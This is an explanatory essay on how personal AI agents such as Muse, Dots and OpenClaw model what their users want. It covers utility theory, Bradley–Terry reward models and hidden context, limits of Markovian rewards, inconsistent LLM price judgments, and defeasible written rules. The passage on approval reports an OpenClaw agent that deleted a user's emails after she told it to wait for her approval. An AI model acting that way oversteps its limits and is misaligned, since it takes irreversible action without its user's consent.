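# How Personal AI Agents Can Represent What Their Users Want: Beyond Single Utility Functions and Fixed Rules

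## What a personal agent has to know about its user

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person over time, using that person's accounts, files and history. It books flights, answers email, moves appointments and buys things. To do this well, it needs a user model, which is whatever the agent stores or infers about what its user wants, in any form, such as a vector of numbers or a page of notes. Building a user model is hard mostly because what people want depends on the situation and is often only half worked out.

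A chatbot and a personal agent can run on the same language model. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), the difference is that a chatbot returns text and waits for another prompt, while an agent carries out several steps, calls outside tools and keeps information between sessions. The user sets a goal and the agent picks the actions. In the brief's travel example, a chatbot drafts an itinerary, while an agent goes to the booking sites, checks prices against the user's learned preferences and willingness to pay, and buys the ticket with a stored card. The agent has then spent the user's money, and if it also wrote to a colleague about the trip, it has sent a message in the user's name. Some agents pause for approval before every action, and others run whole tasks unsupervised.

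### From interface agents to Muse and Dots

Personal agents predate language models. From the early 1990s, Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab built "interface agents", programs that recorded how a person handled email or meeting requests in each situation and predicted the next action from the most similar past cases. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested an action when its confidence passed the lower one and acted on its own when it passed the higher one. Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) later handled spoken requests across many services, but mostly through functions that programmers had prepared in advance. Language models made assistants less dependent on such functions. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) thinks the bigger change is that the new assistants act unprompted, monitoring an inbox, a calendar and a to-do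 list and working out what to raise with the user.

OpenClaw, open-source software by the programmer Peter Steinberger that dates from November 2025, was the first of the new agents to spread widely. People run it on their own machines, which makes its users hard to count, and give it orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. According to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, public interest peaked in March 2026 and had cooled a good deal by the end of August, when a second version shifted its focus to teams and companies.

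Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), on October 21, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day, which comes to some 2.5 million. Internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from some weeks after the launch, showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way. Regular users therefore probably number a few million, well below the 10 million who set it up. Shopping is the most common use. More than a quarter of the people using Muse shop with it, and the average purchase is over $200.

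OpenAI released Dots later in September, at first only to subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to the $20 plan and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and they make purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Siegler lists several competitors, including Anthropic's Duet and the startup Instinct, whose agent messaged users unprompted from the start.

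In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked, that the price of a television its user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A chatbot always has a request to work from, which limits the harm from a poor guess about the user, but an agent that starts tasks by itself has only its user model for deciding which tasks are worth starting. Siegler warns that an agent that is too forward will annoy people, or strike them as creepy, until they switch it off.

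An accurate user model also doesn't help a user whose agent works for somebody else. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and collect a fee, which it expects businesses to pay, on transactions Muse helps bring about. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that companies can steer agents toward their own interests in ways users cannot see, and that the law should impose a duty of loyalty on them. This problem is separate from representing the user's wants, but the two failures can look alike to the user, who gets the wrong thing in both cases.

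### A trip to Chicago

Suppose that Ruth, who lives in Boston with her husband and two children, tells her agent, "Book me a trip to Chicago." She is due to meet a client there at 10 a.m. on Thursday, but she also has a sister there whom the family visits. With her family, she flies in the evening. On work trips she has usually taken the first flight of the day, but since March she has left the evening before on four of her five work trips. She cares about cost, rest and time with her family.

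If the trip is for work, the agent might find three ways to get her to the meeting.

| Option | Total cost | Sleep before the meeting | Evening with her family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 6:00 a.m. flight | $210 | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Wednesday, 9:15 p.m. flight and a hotel | $330 | 6.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Wednesday, 5:30 p.m. flight and a hotel | $370 | 8 hours | none |

"What Ruth wants" could mean several different things here, and everyday speech runs them together.

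- An instruction is what she tells the agent to do: "Book me a trip to Chicago."
- A goal is the state of affairs she is after: sitting in the client's office by ten on Thursday.
- A preference is a ranking of one option over another, in some situation: the 6:00 a.m. flight over the evening one, when she travels alone for work.
- A value is something she cares about that gives her reasons for her preferences: being at home for her children's evenings.
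- An interest is what is good for her, whether or not she wants it or has thought about it: enough sleep before a long day.

These can easily conflict. Booking a flight that lands at noon on Thursday would follow Ruth's instruction but defeat her goal. The 6:00 a.m. flight may satisfy her preference but damage her interest. Whether an agent should ever act on her interest against her preference is a question about paternalism, which no amount of data about Ruth will settle. Values explain preferences, which is one reason some philosophers doubt that preferences are the right thing for an AI system to aim at. OpenAI says that Dots "learn what matters to you". Taken literally, that is a claim about values, but most of what an agent can observe is choices.

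The first difficulty with Ruth's request is that her preferences depend on context. She prefers early flights for work and late ones for family trips, but she doesn't mention which kind of trip this is in her six-word request. Her calendar might answer that this time, but it would help less if her husband and children came along on the work trip, which neither habit covers. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate preferences about manner, such as tone or style of reasoning, which are often stable across tasks, from preferences about subject matter, which vary more with context. Flight times belong to the less stable group, along with much else that an agent spends money on.

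Her preferences also conflict. No trip in the table is best in every column. The cheapest trip gives her the evening at home but three hours less sleep than the most restful one. Ruth can sincerely care about money, sleep and evenings at home and still have no idea how many dollars an hour of sleep is worth to her, because she has never needed to know.

Ruth has not formed some of her preferences yet. For example, she has never considered whether to extend the trip to Sunday so that she can see her sister. If the agent asks, she will answer, but her answer may well depend on whether the question is "Would you like the weekend with your sister?" or "Shall I add three hotel nights for $540?" Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms while choosing or being asked. The agent cannot look it up beforehand because it does not exist yet.

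Ruth's preferences also change, or seem to. Suppose that in earlier years she made 20 work trips, all on the early flight, and that this year she took the evening flight on four of her five trips (80%). Overall, she has taken the early flight on 21 of 25 trips (84%). An agent that counts every trip equally will book the 6:00 a.m. flight with some confidence, and an agent that looks only at this year will book a flight the evening before. Neither count shows why she switched. Perhaps she sleeps worse than she did, or a new employer pays for hotels. Or her agent may have begun listing evening flights first, and she took the top one. If she switched because her employer pays for hotels, she will go back to early flights once it stops paying, but if she switched because she sleeps worse, she will keep taking evening flights and be willing to pay for the hotel herself.

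### Flattening

Any user model leaves things out. Flattening is the loss of differences in context, conflict, reason or time when an agent stores preferences in a simpler form. For example, Ruth's older record has 20 work trips at about 6:00 a.m. If we add 10 family trips at about 6:00 p.m., the average departure time is 10:00 a.m. Ruth has never taken a 10:00 a.m. flight, and on this Thursday one would land in Chicago nearly two hours after her meeting began.

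A label does better than an average here, but its errors are less visible. "Prefers early flights" fits all 20 of her work trips and none of her ten family trips, a pattern that the overall success rate of two-thirds hides. A label can also leave out the reason for a preference. Suppose the agent stores "takes the first flight to work meetings" but not that she does this to be home for dinner with her family. In a week when her husband and children are away, that reason no longer applies. The early flight still saves her $160 compared with the most restful option, but she loses three hours of sleep, and the agent could not tell from the stored preference that her reason for choosing it had gone.

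Flattening does no harm when the missing detail would not have changed the choice. If Ruth always wants an aisle seat, "aisle seat" is a complete record. The harm also depends on what the agent does with the record. When a chatbot suggests the ten o'clock flight, Ruth can make up for what the record lacks, because she knows the flight lands too late for her and can ask for another in a few seconds. An agent that buys the ticket gives her no chance to correct the mistake first. It may also have reserved a hotel, blocked out her calendar and told the client when to expect her, all based on the same mistake. She may never learn that there was an evening flight because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, a user may not see the options that an agent rejected.

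The agent can ask for approval before it commits to anything, as OpenAI's does for purchases. This makes the last step a suggestion again, and for a $300 flight it is surely worth the interruption. But it is a weaker check than a list of flights, because Ruth sees only one proposal, and a plausible proposal is easy to approve when she can't see the alternatives. Approval also takes up time that the agent was meant to save, so users will want to be asked less often as the errands get smaller and more frequent.

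Some agents act without waiting for approval. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to recommend deletions and hold off until she approved. It isn't clear that a richer user model would have helped, because she had already said exactly what she wanted. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he keeps such agents away from his email and bank details partly because they might "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". Preventing this kind of disobedience requires better control of the agent. But even a perfectly obedient agent needs a representation of what its user wants when the instruction is only "Book me a trip to Chicago."

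### From observing to acting

An agent handling Ruth's request can get information about Ruth by observing her past bookings, her calendar and how she responds to its suggestions, or by asking her. Getting a person to state or show preferences through questions, comparisons or conversation is called elicitation. Xu and colleagues note that what users say outright is often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers rely so heavily on inference from behaviour.

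Next the agent stores what it has gathered. The survey lists numerical rewards, embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar preferences close together) and ordinary sentences as ways to do this. Agents such as OpenClaw use ordinary sentences. MK explains in *Your AI agent will run your errands* that a text file, often with a name like soul.md, states what the agent values and what it must not do without asking.

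When the stored preferences conflict, as Ruth's do over the three flights, the agent needs some way to determine which of them governs the choice, a step called arbitration. Every agent that books a flight does this, even if its designers never thought about it, because buying one ticket means passing over the others. After acting, the agent updates the user model with the result. But if the agent picked the evening flight and Ruth went along with it, her history now contains one more evening flight, which the agent may later count as her own choice.

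Xu and colleagues describe the agent as following a policy, π(a | s, h, p), which gives the probability of taking action a given the outside situation s (such as today's fares), the agent's internal state h (including whatever it has retrieved from memory), and its representation p of the user's preferences. They suggest that, at an abstract level, personalizing an agent means favouring the policy with the highest expected value of R(τ), where τ is the full sequence of situations and actions, and R measures how satisfied this particular user is with it. Everything the agent has gathered about Ruth has to fit into p. Maximizing R also assumes that a single number can represent her satisfaction with a trip, including its cost, the lost sleep and the missed dinner.

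## Scoring every option with a single number

A utility function gives every outcome one number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An agent with a utility function for Ruth could score each flight and buy the one that scored highest. Whether such a function exists depends on how orderly her preferences are.

### What the utility theorem proves

Suppose Ruth ranks the 5:30 p.m. flight first, the 9:15 p.m. flight second and the 6:00 a.m. flight last. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but so do 3, 2.9 and 1. The difference matters when the agent has to decide whether to take a risk for her. Say the 5:30 flight is full and she could go on standby, with an 80% chance of a seat and the 6:00 a.m. flight as the fallback. Standby has an expected score of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 under both sets, so the agent would choose it over the 9:15 flight if that flight scores 2,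 but not if it scores 2.9.

The agent therefore needs to know how much more Ruth likes one flight than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with the idea of measuring this through lotteries. The agent gives the best flight a utility of 1 and the worst a 0, then asks Ruth what chance of the best flight, with the worst one otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as the 9:15 flight. If she answers 75%, the 9:15 flight has a utility of 0.75 and she should take the 80% standby, but if she answers 90%, she shouldn't.

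Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this method gives consistent results for all gambles exactly when a person's preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two options, gambles included, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
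- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

The proof builds the utility function from Ruth's answers. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has an equivalent gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence lets us replace each possible result of a complicated gamble with its equivalent without changing how much Ruth likes the gamble. This leaves a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the average utility of the original gamble. Ruth prefers gambles with a higher chance of the best outcome, so she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

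The usual argument for transitivity is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a traveller with an early flight prefers midday flights to early ones, evening to midday, and early to evening. They would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original ticket. Continuity is more plausible than it looks when one outcome is death. Many people who say they would accept no risk of death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

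The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so no utility function fits both choices. Many people see nothing irrational in this pattern, which may also appear when a traveller pays extra for a guaranteed seat but not for an equally large improvement in already uncertain standby odds.

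The theorem's conclusion depends on Ruth satisfying the axioms. It does not show that she does, or that she ought to, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness in particular. It also doesn't show that she assigns a number to each option in her mind, explain why she has the preferences she does, or specify what counts as an outcome.

An agent whose own choices satisfy the axioms also won't necessarily choose well for Ruth. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on the four axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often. Without other instructions, these models also tend to maximize average winnings. One that they studied closely, the small model Qwen3-4B, valued money almost in proportion to its amount and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.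 Ruth may well be more cautious than that, especially about missing a client meeting. If the agent assumes she shares the model's default attitude to risk, its bookings will be coherent but may take risks she wouldn't accept.

### Estimating scores from choices

Personal agents don't normally quiz people about lotteries. Developers usually estimate utilities from ordinary choices, which requires an assumption about how the two are related. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality:

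P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two flights have utilities of 1 and 0.75, the person chooses at random when β is 0, picks the better flight 56% of the time when β is 1, and picks it 92% of the time when β is 10.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, applies the same idea to pairs. It folds β into the scores, so the probability of choosing A over B is e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)), and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. The result is a reward model. Developers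 train chatbots against reward models fitted to many people's comparisons of answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An agent could fit a reward model to a single user's bookings in the same way.

Bradley–Terry scores look like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, but a gap between two scores shows how consistently a person picks the better option, while a gap between two lottery-based utilities shows how much risk the person would take to get it. Ruth always takes the aisle seat when it costs nothing extra, so the fitted gap between aisle and window grows without limit unless the developer penalizes large scores. She might still refuse to pay $5 for the aisle. The two kinds of gap agree only if people choose more consistently when more is at stake for them, as the Boltzmann formula assumes.

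The formula also implies that the relative odds of choosing between two options never depend on what else is on the list. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to pick an early flight or an evening one, and the agent adds a second evening flight almost identical to the first. The formula predicts that her chance of picking an evening flight will rise from a half to two-thirds. It would probably stay at a half, split between the two evening flights.

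### One score for two habits

Another traveller, Daniel, chooses flights less consistently than Ruth. When offered an early flight and a later one, he picks the early flight on 90% of his work trips and 10% of his family trips. Work trips make up 60% of his recorded choices. The agent's records contain the flights but not the reason for each trip.

| Records used | Picks the early flight | Fitted score gap, early minus later | What the agent books |
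|---|---|---|---|
| Work trips only | 90% | 2.20 | Early |
| Family trips only | 10% | −2.20 | Later |
| Everything pooled | 58% | 0.32 | Early |

The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and ln(0.58/0.42) is about 0.32. An agent that buys the higher-scoring flight therefore books the early one every time. Over 100 trips, it picks the flight Daniel would have picked on 58, and it gets 36 of his 40 family trips wrong. An agent that knew which trips were family trips would match his choice on 90.

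More data won't help, because a million pooled records would give the same 0.32. Daniel has a strong preference on both kinds of trip, but an agent might conclude from this score that he barely cares when he flies and that saving $20 justifies switching his flight. With these habits, the pooled score favours the early flight whenever more than half of the records are work trips. If his employer cut back on travel enough, his learned "preference" would flip even though his tastes had stayed the same.

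Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context, meaning that information affecting a person's choices is missing from the learned model's input. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices ranks the options by their Borda count when the data cover all pairs of options equally. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. Here, an option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other options, and Daniel's work trips and family trips are in effect the voters.

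Adding an option to a Borda count can reverse the order of two others. Suppose, to simplify, that Daniel always ranks early above evening above midday on work trips, and evening above midday above early on family trips. If the agent compares only early and evening flights, early wins 60 to 40. Once midday flights are included, early beats each of the other two 60% of the time, while evening beats early 40% of the time and midday 100% of the time. Evening now has the highest average, 70% to early's 60%, and therefore the highest learned score, even though midday is never Daniel's first choice.

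The count also leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose the early flight is worth 1 unit more to Daniel than the later one on a work trip, but 5 units less when he travels with small children. Its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so the later flight has the higher average utility, even though the pooled choices still favour the early one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also found cases in which the two rankings agree, such as when the hidden context acts like random noise that affects all options alike. Daniel's context instead makes one flight better and the other worse.

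The link to Borda is older than machine learning. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found it before Bradley and Terry did, but the early versions assumed that a single set of scores had generated the choices. The 2023 theorem covers the more realistic case in which no single set of scores generated them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each option a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. They used a public set of chatbot comparisons in which half the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and hid which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The distributional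 model's scores indicated that information was missing, because the share of score variation explained by the visible text was 0.53 on the mixture, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its spread, the best version preferred the harmful answer on only 13% of the prompts, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. A booking agent using the same cautious rule would favour flights that are tolerable on every kind of trip, though it would usually be better to find out which kind of trip the user is taking.

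Mixed preferences can also be hard to detect. If Daniel only ever chooses between two flights, a rate of 58% could equally mean that he has two strong habits or that he hardly cares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that researchers cannot identify hidden types of preference from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same aggregation problem.

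Later work mostly tries to model the context. *AllotNet* (2026) lists mixtures of reward models and models that infer a hidden context among these approaches. Its own method learns several sets of weights and a "gate" that chooses among them using observed features. For Daniel, the gate could use the number of passengers on the booking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines the more basic question of when a set of comparisons fits the Bradley–Terry model.

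### Wishes that depend on the past

Suppose Ruth tells her agent that she wants at most two trips a month. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to maximize reward, the standard way to score a course of action is to add up the rewards for each step. The reward is normally Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. If the state includes today's fares and the client's request but no record of earlier trips, the third booking of the month can get the same reward as the first.

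If booking a trip earns reward r, then booking n similar trips earns n × r. When r is positive, the third trip adds as much reward as the first, and when r is negative, the agent should never book a trip. To match Ruth's wish, the total would have to rise for two trips and then fall, which no value of r can produce. Discounting later rewards would shrink the third trip's reward without changing its sign.

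Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that the problem is general. They considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of whole histories, and found examples of each that no Markovian reward can express. One example has two states with two actions in each, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both. Similarly, a user might accept an early flight on Monday or Thursday, but not on both days. If no early flights, Monday only and Thursday only must all score the same, then each early flight adds nothing to the total, so taking both also scores the same. A small penalty on every early flight would rank "both" last, but it would also rank one early flight below none, which the user didn't ask for. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable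 reward for a given task and environment, or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express tasks in three further classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve an attitude to risk.

The obvious fix is to keep count of the month's trips. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail an organized way to do this. A reward machine is a small diagram of states in which events trigger moves between states and rewards depend on the current state. In the paper's example of a coffee-fetching robot, the machine stays in one state until the robot has the coffee, then moves to a second state in which delivering it to the office earns a reward. A reward machine for Ruth's wish needs three states.

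| Trips booked this month | Reward for another booking | Next state after booking |
|---|---|---|
| None | Positive | One |
| One | Positive | Two |
| Two | Large penalty | Two |

The machine returns to the first row at the start of each month. The reward now depends only on the current situation and the machine's state, so standard learning algorithms work again.

Another approach is to score entire histories, which can express any wish about the past, but there are far too many histories. If Ruth can take between zero and five trips a month, a single year has 6¹² possible patterns, or about 2.2 billion, without counting differences in flight times. The reward machine needs just three states because someone has already worked out that only the monthly count matters.

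Reward machines also have limits. They can count only up to a fixed number, so they can't express "more family trips than work trips over my lifetime" unless the designer caps the count. The original kind also gives identical events the same reward, but Ruth might rate two identical trips differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to such noisy rewards. Someone also has to build the machine. Programmers used to do this, but systems such as *RM-VLM* (2026) now generate reward machines from descriptions in ordinary language.

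### Asking a language model for a price

As a shortcut, a personal agent that runs on a language model can give the model a description of the user, ask how much this person would pay for each option, and treat the answers as utilities in dollars. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers.

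They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If both kinds of answer come from one utility function, and utility falls by one unit for each dollar spent, the answers must agree. Suppose a model estimates that Ruth would pay at most $300 for the 6:00 a.m. flight, which costs $210, and at most $400 for the 5:30 p.m. flight, which costs $370. She would gain $90 from the first and $30 from the second, so the evening flight would have to be $60 cheaper to make her indifferent. If the model is asked to compare the two directly and answers that the evening flight could cost $20 more, the agent will book a different flight depending on which kind of question it asked.

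Another test used only comparisons. The value of moving from A to C should equal the value of moving from A to B plus that of moving from B to C.

In late July 2026 the team asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. Every question came with a one- or two-sentence description of the user, such as one that began "Keeping the trip short is my main priority." For each description, the researchers found the utility function closest to the average answers, allowing it to assign any value to each item. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the prices involved. The last column shows how often, out of 48 comparisons, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options.

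| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 2.1% |

The statistical test of consistency allows for random variation between calls, but five of the models still failed it for all nine descriptions, and Qwen failed it for four. Most of the inconsistency was between answers to the two kinds of question, which differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Chains of comparisons were more consistent, though in a small extra test every model's error grew when the researchers divided one change into eight or sixteen steps instead of two.

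For flights, the remaining error was between $8 and $18. That would seldom matter when one option is $100 better than another, but it could easily change which of two close options scores higher. The hotel errors were much larger, from $104 to $247. They may be larger than the errors in everyday bookings, because the hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, which produced unusual offers such as a five-star hotel for $100.

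The experiment included no human users, and people's statements about what they would pay also change with the wording, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people they represent. The dollar-for-dollar assumption also rules out a strict budget, which a real traveller may have. Still, an agent that uses these numbers should ask for them in more than one way before it spends much money, and check with the user when the answers disagree.

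### Writing the context into the outcomes

A defender of utility functions can answer most of this by saying that the outcomes were badly described. "An early flight on a work trip" and "an early flight with the children" are different outcomes, and one utility function can score the first high and the second low. "A first trip this month" and "a third trip this month" are also different outcomes. Even Allais's gamblers may regard "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as worse than plain "nothing", and their preferences violate no axiom when the outcomes are described this way. This follows a long-held view in decision theory that the description of an outcome should include everything that matters to the person.

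The philosopher John Broome replies that anyone could escape any cycle of preferences by splitting one outcome into several, and then transitivity would no longer forbid anything. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines this reply. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He explains that staying home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Treating these as two different outcomes removes the cycle.

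Broome's remedy allows a distinction between outcomes only where it would be rational to care about it. James Dreier's milder test requires only that Maurice himself care about the difference. This suits a personal agent better, because the agent is meant to serve Maurice's concerns and can ask him about them. Mamou objects that comparing hypothetical outcomes can pass people whose real reasons are different and fail people whose reasons are good, and that checking every possible distinction would take a great many comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other theorists accept that the axioms exclude very little and treat expected utility as a way of organizing what we know about a person.

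The defence shows that Daniel can have a utility function, but his agent would still have to learn it. The more finely the agent divides the outcomes, the fewer past choices it has for scoring each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if there is no limit on the divisions, a function that gives a score of one to exactly what Daniel did fits his record perfectly, but it would not help the agent plan his next trip.

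## Written rules and standing instructions

A user can also skip the scores and write down what the agent should do. Ruth might keep a list in her agent's settings, or in a text file that the agent rereads before each task. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, an overview for developers, distinguishes five categories: facts, hard constraints, standing preferences, current instructions, and limits on what the agent may do alone. Ruth's list for the Chicago trip could contain one of each.

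| Entry | Role | Effect on the booking |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting starts at 10 a.m. on Thursday. | Fact | Excludes flights that land too late |
| No flights after 8 p.m. | Hard constraint | Excludes the 9:15 p.m. flight |
| I like a full night's sleep before a client meeting. | Standing preference | Puts the 5:30 p.m. flight above the 6:00 a.m. one |
| Get me a window seat this time. | Current instruction | Overrides her usual aisle seat for this trip only |
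| Ask me before you spend more than $350. | Delegation limit | The agent prepares the $370 booking and waits |

Editing the list doesn't change the language model. The harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its actions, adds the relevant entries to that input along with Ruth's request, her calendar and the day's fares. Ideally, the model then drops every flight that breaks a hard constraint, ranks the rest by her softer preferences and proposes one. If a developer has also programmed some of the limits, the harness checks the proposal against them before sending anything to the airline.

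Under a hard constraint, a small violation counts the same as a large one. A rule against flights after 8 p.m. excludes an 8:05 flight that costs $200 less, just as it excludes one at 11 p.m. If the constraints exclude every flight, the agent has to know which one to relax, and a plain list doesn't rank them.

### Three flights after 8 p.m.

The 8 p.m. rule works well on the ordinary trip to Chicago. It excludes the 9:15 flight, and the agent chooses between the other two based on Ruth's wish for sleep.

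Suppose that Ruth's sister goes into hospital on a Tuesday evening. The last flight to Chicago leaves at 8:40 p.m., and the next is at 6:00 a.m. The 8:40 flight breaks the rule, but Ruth would almost certainly want to be on it. She meant the rule to hold unless something serious came up, but she never wrote the "unless". Philosophers call a rule like this defeasible, meaning that further facts can cancel the conclusion it supports. In ordinary deductive logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Here, the departure time is enough reason to reject the flight until the agent learns about the hospital. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law in 1949. He argued that a proper explanation of what a contract is must list the things that defeat one, such as fraud or duress.

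If the airline delays Ruth's 5:30 p.m. flight to 8:20, it isn't clear whether her rule about flights after 8 p.m. applies. If the rule refers to the scheduled time, the agent should do nothing. If it refers to when she actually flies, the agent should move her to the morning flight, perhaps while she is standing at the gate. Her reason for the rule would help to settle this. If late nights exhaust her, the delay matters, but if she wanted to put her children to bed, she may already be too far from home to do that.

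In 1958 Hart discussed a similar problem with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. On Hart's view, general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it, and better drafting can only change where the penumbra begins. Hart later gave two reasons for this. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The second reason is more troublesome for a personal agent, because Ruth may have no view about delayed flights for the agent to discover.

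Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that a rule's purpose matters even where its words look clear. He gave the example of a working army truck that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet the ban may well not have been meant for it. The 8:40 flight to the hospital is a similar case, because its departure time is clear and only the rule's purpose shows that the rule shouldn't apply.

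### Ten circumstances, 1,024 cases

Ruth could try to write down the exceptions in advance. Suppose ten yes-or-no circumstances might affect whether she would accept a late flight, including whether the trip is for work, the children are coming, there is an emergency, or she has a meeting the next morning. These ten can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and an eleventh would double that to 2,048.

Ruth doesn't need 1,024 rules, because one rule can cover many combinations. "Unless there is an emergency" covers the 512 in which there is one. If each circumstance had a separate effect, ten lines would be enough. The difficulty comes from circumstances that interact. In an emergency, a late flight may be fine if Ruth is alone but a bad idea if she has two small children with her who could stay with their father until morning. Ten circumstances make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, any of which might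 need its own exception, and nobody will check them all. The list also contains only circumstances that Ruth thought of or that her agent picked up on earlier trips, and a rule learned on one kind of trip may not apply to another.

### What rules are good for

Despite these gaps, rules have advantages that scores lack. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours judgment over rules but credits rules with several benefits. They are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. This last benefit matters for an agent that reads email from strangers.

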